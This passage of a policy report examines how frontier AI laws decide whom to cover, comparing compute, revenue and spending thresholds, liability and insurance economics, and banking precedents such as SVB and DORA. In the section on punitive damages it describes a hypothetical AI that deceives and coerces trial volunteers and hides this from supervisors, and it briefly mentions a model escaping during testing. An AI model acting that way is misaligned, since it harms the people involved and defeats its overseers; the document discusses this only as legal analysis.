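New York and Illinois will also require a large developer to file a statement naming its major owners and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. In Illinois, the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

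### User numbers and market position

Compute and revenue do not measure how many people rely on a product. Two EU laws for online services use criteria that come closer. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Four months after the Commission designates a service, the company must start assessing systemic risks at least once a year, reducing them, and paying for independent audits. The assessment covers effects on fundamental rights, elections and the protection of minors, so it can identify an ongoing condition that would not appear in any incident report.

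Chatbots fall less clearly under this law, which covers services that carry, store or search content from other people. A chatbot composes its own answers, but one that searches the web looks more like a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it. As of the end of 2025, the Commission had designated no stand-alone chatbot. Any later designation would appear on its published list.

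The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, designates companies as "gatekeepers". The Commission presumes that a company is one if it meets all of these conditions:

- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion;
- the same core service in at least three member states;
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in each of the last three years.

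As under the AI Act, a company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a company that falls below the thresholds. The list of core services includes search engines and virtual assistants but does not name chatbots, and no chatbot had been the basis of a designation by the end of 2025. A designation would do little for safety because the duties, such as a ban on ranking one's own products above a rival's, concern competition.

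### Who can change a threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. It can also add benchmarks to the test. It can designate a single model without changing the test.

California's threshold can change only through a new statute. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department's call for public comments, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, closed in June 2026. If legislators adopted the first recommendations during 2027, the new definitions would normally take effect in January 2028, when the 10^26 threshold would have been in force for two years.

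Earlier drafts were more flexible. In one version of SB 1047, summarised by LegiPlex, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model each year by regulation. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adopt a different threshold, based for example on development cost, test results or company size. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments replaced this power with the yearly recommendations. Elected legislators therefore keep control over who is covered, but changes take longer.

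The Department must prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether it is covered. These criteria favour compute and revenue over measures of capability. Bommasani and colleagues had advised that a state should be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold.

New York and Illinois also use yearly recommendations, but their agencies' first reports are due later, in January 2028 and January 2029 respectively. New York's act has a section on rulemaking, but its thresholds are in the statute, and an agency ordinarily cannot change a number the legislature has enacted.

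### Regulating companies by research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace model thresholds with a test of how much a company spends on AI research. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and the test could instead count only spending on compute.

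They argue in part that many dangers do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, hire a saboteur, abolish an internal safety check, or run hundreds of small models together, each trained with little compute. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose pills do not change after shipping. The rules for large banks also apply to whole companies.

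A company-wide rule also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, so requiring a report for each "new" one invites disputes. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found, and separately before an especially risky decision. Their trigger would also need fewer updates, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Kaplan's compute figures strengthen this point, because a $1 billion test would cover Anthropic however little compute went into a particular Claude model.

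The most obvious way to evade the rule is to spread spending among several corporate entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already look through such structures in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. A statute can also address much of this directly, as SB 53 does with its affiliate rule.

They find under-inclusion more worrying. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a $1 billion test would miss most of the people who could misuse them. They concede they have no very good answer. Strict controls on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They think large developers would still need their own rules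 then. This is a fair defence of the rule as one part of a system, but it does not answer Newsom's objection.

Research spending is also harder to verify than revenue. A data centre may train models one week and serve customers the next, so an accountant has to decide how much of its cost is research. Private companies rarely publish what they spend on research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept, as an intermediate step, a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. SB 53 partly follows this approach. The framework it requires must cover internal governance and security, but most of the law's duties still concern individual frontier models.

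### Federal pre-emption and voluntary testing

Federal law could override all of the state triggers. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would pre-empt state laws.

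An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a valid rule by an agency with authority from Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress had passed no such act by June 2026, and the three testing bills described earlier were still proposals in December. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It also overrides city and county rules on the same subject from 2025 onwards.

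The administration's one move towards reviewing models before release followed a demonstration of capability. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then considered government review before release, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe". The resulting order, issued in June, set up a voluntary framework under which participating companies give the government early access to their models. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing body, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

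This policy is an example of a capability trigger, because it was prompted by what a model could do. But it imposes no duty, so a company can stay out of the framework however capable its model is. The government did impose a binding restriction that month, with a 12 June export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

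## Economic theory: when liability after harm is enough

Any company can be sued, whatever its revenue or training compute. If the prospect of paying for harm made AI developers careful enough, the thresholds in the EU and state laws would add costs with little benefit. Economists worked out decades ago when that prospect is enough, with falling trees, car accidents and asbestos in mind.

### Shavell's four factors

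Shavell (1984) compared liability with safety regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. He knows the tree better than any official could, he can probably pay for a garage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. Asbestos is the opposite case. The harm can exceed the company's assets, and a patient may never learn what caused a cancer that appears decades later.

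A frontier AI developer is like the man with the tree on the first factor, because it knows far more about its own models than a regulator does. But nobody yet understands some of the risks well, and liability can discourage a company from studying them. Ketan Ramakrishnan calls this effect perverse in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the dangers. Officials may also know things that developers do not, such as which groups are trying to obtain a biological weapon.

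Whether a developer can pay for a harm depends on how large the harm is. A large developer can compensate a family or a business, but Ramakrishnan argues that some misuse of a foundation model could bankrupt even the richest developer.

The chance of a suit varies just as much. Relatives who blame a chatbot for a death know which company made the chatbot, and several families have sued. The victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model wrote the code. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects harms from AI to be more concentrated and easier to trace than those from climate change. That seems right for an agent that leaves logs, but not for slightly biased hiring software, because few applicants would lose enough to make a suit worthwhile.

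Liability is usually cheaper than regulation because legal costs arise only after harm occurs. But lawsuits are expensive, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Inspecting frontier AI developers should also be cheaper than inspecting most industries, because there are so few developers.

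### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer can spend $50 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%. Expected harm falls from $100 million to $20 million a year, so the precaution saves society $80 million a year, $30 million more than it costs.

Now suppose the developer has only $1 billion in assets. It cannot lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected liability from $10 million to $2 million. The developer would spend $50 million to save $8 million, so it skips the precaution. If victims have only a 50% chance of tracing the harm to the developer, the saving shrinks to $4 million.

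In Shavell's notation, society wants to minimise x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. The firm minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where q is the chance of a suit and y is the firm's assets. A low q weakens the incentive even for a firm with plenty of money:

| Developer's assets | Chance that victims trace the harm | Damages a court would award | Expected liability the precaution saves | Does the developer pay $50 million for it? |
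|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | $10 billion | $8 million | No |
| $1 billion | 50% | $10 billion | $4 million | No |
| $20 billion | 100% | $10 billion | $80 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | 50% | $10 billion | $40 million | No |
| $20 billion | 50% | $20 billion | $80 million | Yes |

The last row applies a standard remedy for injurers who sometimes escape suit, in which courts multiply damages by 1/q. Here that means doubling them. This has no effect on the $1 billion firm, which could not pay the original amount.

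These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, the precaution would remove all of the firm's expected liability, because a careful firm owes nothing. A developer with $6 billion would save $48 million under strict liability and $60 million under negligence, so only negligence would persuade it to spend the $50 million. The $1 billion firm would save $10 million under negligence and still refuse. Ramakrishnan favours negligence partly because it would persuade some mid-sized firms to spend the money, though this advantage depends on courts recognising the precaution as reasonable care.

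He also writes that after a first disaster, a developer that expects to lose everything in court may race ahead with riskier projects in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose from a second disaster. He calls this a gamble for resurrection.

A regulator that required the precaution would not have to worry about the firm's assets in the same way, but it would have to know how well the precaution works. If the precaution cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, it would cost $50 million and prevent $10 million in expected harm. The penalty would also have to be large enough to make the firm comply. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not by itself persuade a firm to spend $50 million.

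### Why liability and regulation can work together

In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell parties apart and must set the same standard for all. In his numerical example, parties could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. This is too much for parties that could cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for the rest.

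Adding liability can let the regulator set a lower standard. If every party has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit, the best standard drops to $70, because the more dangerous parties now spend more than the minimum to avoid paying damages. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, liability is too weak to have this effect, and the best standard is $86.12, the same as without liability. By this reasoning, lawsuits can do much to prevent AI harms that a developer could pay for, but preventing catastrophes depends almost entirely on regulation.

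Kolstad and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 1990) found a reason to combine safety regulation with liability even for a firm that can pay and is certain to be sued. Under negligence, the firm has to guess how much care a court will later demand. Its expected cost is C(x) + A(x)R(x), where x is its level of care, C is the cost of that care, A is expected harm, and R is the chance that a court will find its care inadequate. More care reduces both A and R, but the firm counts a reduction in harm only to the extent that it expects to pay for that harm.

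Suppose, for example, that the socially best amount to spend on care is $50 million. At that level, expected harm is $20 million, and each extra dollar of care prevents about a dollar of harm.

- If the firm thinks a court will demand between $45 million and $55 million, with every figure equally likely, then spending $50 million leaves a 50% chance of losing and $10 million in expected damages. Another $5 million removes that risk entirely, so the firm spends too much.
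- If the firm thinks the court could demand anything from nothing to $100 million, another $5 million lowers the chance of losing only from 50% to 45%. Expected damages fall by about $3 million, and the firm spends too little.

A legal minimum helps when the firm is unsure what standard of care courts will apply. Suppose a regulator requires at least $30 million of care, and the firm concludes that no court will now accept less. It then expects the courts' standard to fall between $30 million and $100 million, and its chance of losing in court if it spends $50 million rises from 50% to about 71%. Its cheapest choice is now to spend $50 million, the best level for society. The minimum can be well below that level because fear of a lawsuit leads the firm to spend the rest. Requiring the full $50 million would make the firm overspend, and so would adding any minimum where the courts' standard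 is already clear.

Kolstad and colleagues use genetic engineering, which was new at the time, as their example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as the settled case. Frontier AI is closer to genetic engineering, since courts have only begun to decide what reasonable care means for a foundation model. Kolstad and colleagues' model leaves out bankruptcy and assumes that everyone knows exactly what the regulator requires, which is optimistic for AI. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) added a mild premise that the argument needed in a comment on the article.

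Unpredictable courts can also discourage useful work. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that safety standards can encourage innovation if meeting them reduces or eliminates a firm's liability.

### What happens when a threshold moves

Training compute is only a proxy for danger, so a compute threshold can cover safe models and miss dangerous ones. In a hypothetical set of 40 models, 10 are dangerous. The $50 million precaution prevents $80 million of expected harm from a dangerous model and none from a safe one. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers eight models, six of them dangerous. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers 20 models, nine of them dangerous.

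| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | Safe models covered | Net saving if every covered model needs the precaution | Net saving if a $5 million test comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 | 2 | $80 million | $140 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 11 | Loss of $280 million | $170 million |

Lowering the threshold reduces under-inclusion and increases over-inclusion. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the law requires of the extra models. Requiring the precaution for 12 more models costs $600 million and prevents $240 million of harm. Testing all 12 and requiring the precaution only for the three dangerous ones costs $210 million and prevents the same harm, for a net gain of $30 million. This assumes that the test is always right, and the gain would be smaller if it missed dangerous models.

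This suggests that the threshold for a duty should rise with the cost of complying, so cheap duties such as testing or reporting should have low thresholds. Moving a threshold can only reduce one error, missing dangerous systems or covering safe ones, by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better measure of danger.

A dangerous model from a firm with few assets and little compute can escape both the threshold and the incentive to avoid damages.

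### The case for waiting until there is harm

Many opponents of frontier AI laws think that legislators are guessing about the danger and that the guesses are expensive. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument to Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (Thierer, 2025), saying that Europe treats inventors as "guilty until proven innocent". He wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI but let them punish harmful uses under general laws, such as those on consumer protection and discrimination. He is less opposed to early federal action, and would have federal standards bodies oversee the safety of frontier models.

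The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, also wants states to concentrate on harmful uses. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue on its behalf that audits and safety protocols burden companies without a legal department most. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. They add that a small developer forced to study catastrophes may neglect ordinary safety problems that affect more people, and that assessing only a product's risks can discourage its release even when its benefits are much larger.

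The complaint about small companies is strong against a law that covers everyone, but much weaker against SB 53, whose main duties fall only on companies above its revenue threshold. The point about guesswork is stronger. Ramakrishnan himself argued in 2024 that strict rules might be premature because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he has since changed his mind because he thinks they are now emerging.

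Punishing harmful use also depends on having a user who can pay damages. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is judgment-proof, meaning he cannot pay for the harm he causes, and prison may not deter him either. One of Shavell's remedies is vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the injurer pay as well. Applied to AI, this could mean holding the developer liable for misuse, which goes beyond regulating use. When a model escapes during internal testing, there may be no outside user to hold liable.

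### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a harm too large to pay for, and proposes charging for the risk before such a harm occurs. When an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of that catastrophe.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would also receive $20 million in punitive damages.

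Weil concedes that courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that they hesitate to award high multiples of the actual harm. The ratio here would be 200 to 1. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules.

The sum also depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can observe. A jury that put it at 0.02% would award $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that any safety policy needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers regulation, but it does not make the jury's estimate reliable. Moreover, a regulator that requires a sensible precaution can do some good even if its estimate of the probability is wrong by a factor of ten.

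Shavell's 1/q rule raises another difficulty. If only one in ten equally risky deployments leads to a lawsuit before any catastrophe, a $2 billion award makes developers expect to pay only $200 million per deployment. The award would have to be $20 billion to match the risk, but the judgment-proof problem would then return, since a developer with $1 billion in assets could not pay even $2 billion.

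Weil acknowledges that the plan works badly if warning accidents are rare. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he suggested that the damages formula should heavily weight how strongly the small harm is correlated with the large risk. A developer would then gain most from precautions that reduce both.

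Larger awards also give a company more reason not to investigate its own risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and personal liability for directors who hired no independent investigators before a catastrophe. He doubts these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs.

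Some events would never reach a jury under Weil's plan. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody suffers a loss that a court would compensate, there may be no outside victim to sue. Weil lists harms that tort law cannot handle, including election disinformation. In another of his examples, a company publishes its model and helps rivals catch up, which leads another developer to rush out something dangerous, and no court would hold the first company responsible.

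### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and the required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would need either an affordable policy or enough capital to insure itself before it could deploy the model. This brings back a trigger that applies before harm, and Weil calls it a bit of a hybrid.

If the law makes the developer with $1 billion in assets insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium is $100 million a year without the precaution and $20 million with it. The developer now saves $80 million by spending $50 million, so it takes the precaution.

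This result depends on the insurer being able to see whether the developer has taken the precaution. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way and the developer saves nothing by taking it, whereas without insurance it would have saved $8 million. Shavell (2005) reaches this conclusion in general terms in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, and also warns that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets whose work would be worth having. Insurance also does not solve the problem of untraced harm. With a 50% chance of suit, the precaution lowers the fair premium from $50 million to $10 million, and the $40 million saving does not cover its cost.

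Nuclear power is the usual precedent. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to insure and, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, caps their liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI, under which the developer alone would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", up to a cap. The proposal would set the cap well above what the developer could pay by itself and require insurance to match. Such a cap need not invite carelessness, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose.

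Weil opposes the cap because it leaves the public to bear the worst losses. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so the incentive from liability matters less there, but that nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the whole risk. However, there may be no insurer willing to cover $1 trillion, in which case his rule becomes a ban on deployment.

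Weil and Arnold (2025) told the experts drafting California's frontier AI report that insurance also needs to be backed by liability, because insurance alone would probably not make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. But stricter liability would raise costs that consumers eventually pay, Mark Geistfeld argues in an abstract that LexBlog reproduces, because it would add a second layer of cover for the many victims who already have health or other insurance.

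The private market is still young. A reply to sceptics on the Institute for Law & AI website, by an employee of one of the new AI insurers, describes several start-ups competing to price the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that established insurers are moving away from AI coverage, but expresses hope for a repeat of the 2010s, when nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard in computer security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more doubtful that insurers can do the same for AI. Their doubt seems justified for the largest risks. An insurer can easily check whether a customer uses multi-factor authentication, but nobody has yet found an equally simple check for whether a model will deceive its developer.

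## Historical record: size limits and designation in banking

A failing bank is judgment-proof almost by definition, because it fails when it can no longer pay what it owes. Governments therefore rely mainly on safety rules that apply in advance, and since the 2008 financial crisis they have reserved the strictest rules for banks that are large or hard to replace. Regulators have had more than a decade to see how banks respond to these structure triggers.

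### The $50 billion line

Before the financial crisis, US banks of every size followed broadly the same safety rules, according to *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, a report for Congress (Labonte, 2023). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to set tougher standards for any bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with more than $50 billion in assets. These standards covered capital, stress tests, liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly), and plans for winding the company up.

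In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. The Fed kept the power to apply most of the standards to companies between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 it chose to apply a light version. Supporters of the change thought banks of this size were unlikely to endanger the financial system and did not need the same rules as the largest banks.

The trigger also depended on corporate form. Zions, a regional bank, got rid of its holding company in 2018, reportedly to escape the tougher regime. A council of regulators released it from that regime after finding that it posed no significant risk to the financial system. Signature Bank and First Republic had no holding companies, so most of the Dodd-Frank standards never applied to them, even though each had more than $100 billion in assets when it failed in 2023.

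### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets passed $50 billion in 2017, $100 billion in 2020 and $200 billion in 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March, when its parent company had about $212 billion in assets.

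That was below the $250 billion line but above the Fed's own $100 billion line, so some of the tougher standards applied, but they took effect slowly. The company qualified in June 2021, its liquidity duties began in July 2022, and its first Fed stress test would have been in 2024.

The Federal Reserve's review of SVB's failure, published in April 2023, lists four causes. The bank's board and managers failed to manage their risks, supervisors underestimated its weaknesses, and supervisors did not make it fix the ones they found. Only the fourth cause concerns the thresholds, and it also includes a general shift towards lighter supervision. In July 2018 the Fed raised its threshold for heightened supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer scrutiny of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours for the company fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020,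 partly because of the pandemic, while it was growing fast. When it joined the large-bank group, its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20.

The most important of the old rules was the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. The review also estimates that SVB would have fallen about $8 billion short of this requirement in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023, but would have met the reduced version that was due to apply to it later in 2023.

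This is weaker evidence against the 2018 increase than it appears. The Federal Reserve explains that the full ratio would have applied because SVB had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure. That trigger was separate from the $50 billion line, and regulators dropped it when they rewrote the rules in 2019. The missing $14 billion would also have covered only about a tenth of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw.

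The old rules would have required SVB to count the fall in value of some of its bonds, which would have cut its reported capital by $1.9 billion, but Labonte notes that the bank would still have been classed as well capitalised. He also points out that the Fed's harshest stress scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, while SVB's problem was rising ones. The old rules would also have required the company to run its own stress tests, which the review suggests might have helped it see its particular risks.

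The reviewers write that it is difficult to separate the causes of a single failure, and that under the old rules SVB might have limited its size or foreign business to stay below the thresholds. They conclude, in a passage quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, had helped design the Dodd-Frank Act, so he had little reason to understate the effect of loosening it.

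One duty that did apply to Silicon Valley Bank was to run an internal liquidity stress test, which it failed repeatedly from July 2022. Its managers responded partly by switching to less cautious assumptions, and supervisors treated the shortfall as an operational matter although it broke a regulation. The company had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar firms. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to make the company address these findings, but it failed before they delivered the agreement. The structure trigger worked, since it brought in a test that detected the problem eight months before the failure, but nobody acted on the result in time.

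The failure also undermined the case for the $250 billion threshold. Officials feared that runs would spread to other banks, so they guaranteed every deposit at SVB and Signature. Total assets had been a poor measure of this danger, which came from large, uninsured deposits held by customers who knew one another and withdrew their money together.

### MetLife and designation by name

Some of the firms at the centre of the 2008 crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, were not bank holding companies, so an asset threshold for banks would have missed them. Dodd-Frank therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The council can designate a non-bank financial company if its distress or its activities could threaten US financial stability, and the Fed then supervises it under the tougher regime. By the end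 of 2014 the council had designated AIG, Prudential, MetLife and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation as arbitrary and capricious, the usual legal standard for unreasoned agency decisions. The council had promised in its own guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but with MetLife it assumed the distress and studied only the consequences. It had not properly estimated the losses other firms would suffer. It had also refused to weigh the cost of designation to MetLife, which the judge held it had to do.

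The government appealed, but the Trump administration later dropped the case. The council released the other three companies between 2016 and 2018, and Labonte notes that some had shrunk or changed substantially by then. GE Capital had sold most of its business, so designation may have given it a reason to become less dangerous. The insurers are a less encouraging example because their designations ended before the Fed had finalised the stricter rules for them.

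The statute still lets the council designate firms, but the council has not done so for more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. Its policy has changed with the party in government. Guidance from 2019 made designation a last resort, guidance from 2023 made it easier, and in March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose a return to most of the 2019 approach. Under the proposal, the council would start with risky activities, whichever firms carry them out, and designate a company only if that approach "cannot be, or is not" adequate (quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Before designating a company, it would also have to find that the expected benefits justified the costs (Orrick, 2026).

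The European Commission's power to designate AI models below the EU compute threshold looks easier to use than FSOC's, because the Commission doesn't have to show how a model would cause a crisis. But a provider could still challenge a designation in court. FSOC's record suggests that a regulator may use such a power only a few times even when the law doesn't limit how often, so it is a weak substitute for a threshold that covers the right firms from the start.

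### A score for systemic importance

For the very largest banks, regulators replaced a single measure of size with a score. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, uses it to identify global systemically important banks. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) describes the US version, in which five categories count equally:

- size;
- interconnectedness, which reflects a bank's dealings with other financial firms;
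- substitutability, or how easily others could take over services such as payments;
- complexity;
- cross-border activity.

A bank works out its share of the global total for each of 12 indicators in these categories. It multiplies each share by a weight and by 10,000, then adds the results. A bank with 2.35% of every global total would score 235. Any US bank holding company that scores 130 or more is systemically important and must hold extra capital.

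The extra capital rises in steps. Under the international method, a score from 130 to 229 adds 1% of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are), and a score from 230 to 329 adds 1.5%. The bank with 235 points could therefore lower its requirement by half a percentage point by shrinking its indicators by 3%. If it had $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, it would need $5 billion less capital. US banks must also calculate a second score, which replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term funding, and meet whichever requirement is higher.

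The score relies heavily on figures from a single date, 31 December, which gives a bank a reason to shrink in late December and grow again in January. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found that systemically important banks do cut a range of activities at year-end and get lower capital requirements as a result. The effect was stronger for banks with more to gain and for those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

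Banks might shrink at year-end for other reasons, such as taxes or other reporting rules. To test this, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, compared how different groups of banks changed over the same period, and concluded that the scoring system causes part of the shrinkage. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that window dressing explained about half of a year-end contraction that the committee's researchers measured, with large adjustments in derivatives. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, from the Financial Services Forum, disputes the evidence. The Forum lobbies for the biggest US banks, which would bear the cost of more frequent measurement.

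Regulators have agreed with the researchers. In March 2026 the Fed proposed averaging several indicators that it now measures on a single date and making the steps smaller. In October 2026 the Basel Committee, which had used the score for more than a decade, published final changes to address window dressing and a consultation on the whole method, according to BIS's *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026).

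AI developers could not copy the year-end trick exactly. Training compute accumulates over a run, and annual revenue covers twelve months, so neither figure drops when a company cuts back for a day. The comparable move would be to change how they make their models, for example by training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

Because the score measures a bank's share of a global total, its threshold, unlike a fixed number, does not become stricter merely because the whole industry grows. A rule for AI could likewise cover models within some distance of the current leaders, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests. But a developer could not easily know in advance whether the rule covered it, because that would depend on its rivals' models.

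### Designating the suppliers that banks depend on

Two of the score's categories, interconnectedness and substitutability, measure integration among banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, extends the idea to the technology companies that serve banks. A cloud provider's failure could stop payments across a continent even if the provider is not a bank and takes no financial risk.

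DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider:

- how far a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number and total assets of the firms that use it;
- how important those firms are to the financial system;
- how much the firms rely on the supplier for critical functions, including through subcontractors;
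- how hard it would be to replace the supplier or move to another.

The data come from the supplier's customers. Every financial firm under DORA must keep a register of its technology contracts, and ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities combined these registers to work out who depended on whom. This avoids the problem of firms deciding for themselves whether a rule covers them, which led to the "null compliance" in New York. The authorities also ask whether customers could switch suppliers, which a count of business users doesn't show.

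EU regulators published their first list of critical technology providers under DORA in November 2025, with 19 companies. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, as well as data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms. No company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, was on it. But the big cloud companies sell access to AI models, including other developers' models, so supervisors may be able to examine part of a bank's dependence on AI through the cloud companies. A model developer could also qualify for the list if enough banks came to rely on it for critical work, even if they bought its model through a cloud company.

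Each critical supplier gets a lead overseer, which can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using that supplier. Such an order is hard to carry out because the authorities chose these suppliers partly for being difficult to replace.

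### DORA's incident tests

DORA also has an event trigger, with much more exact tests than the AI laws. A financial firm must report a "major" technology incident to its regulator. An EU regulation from 2024 defines one as an incident that affects critical services and either involves a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss, or passes at least two of these tests:

| What the firm measures | When the incident passes the test |
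|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | It affects more than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of financial counterparties, more than 10% of normal daily transactions, or any client the firm considers especially important |
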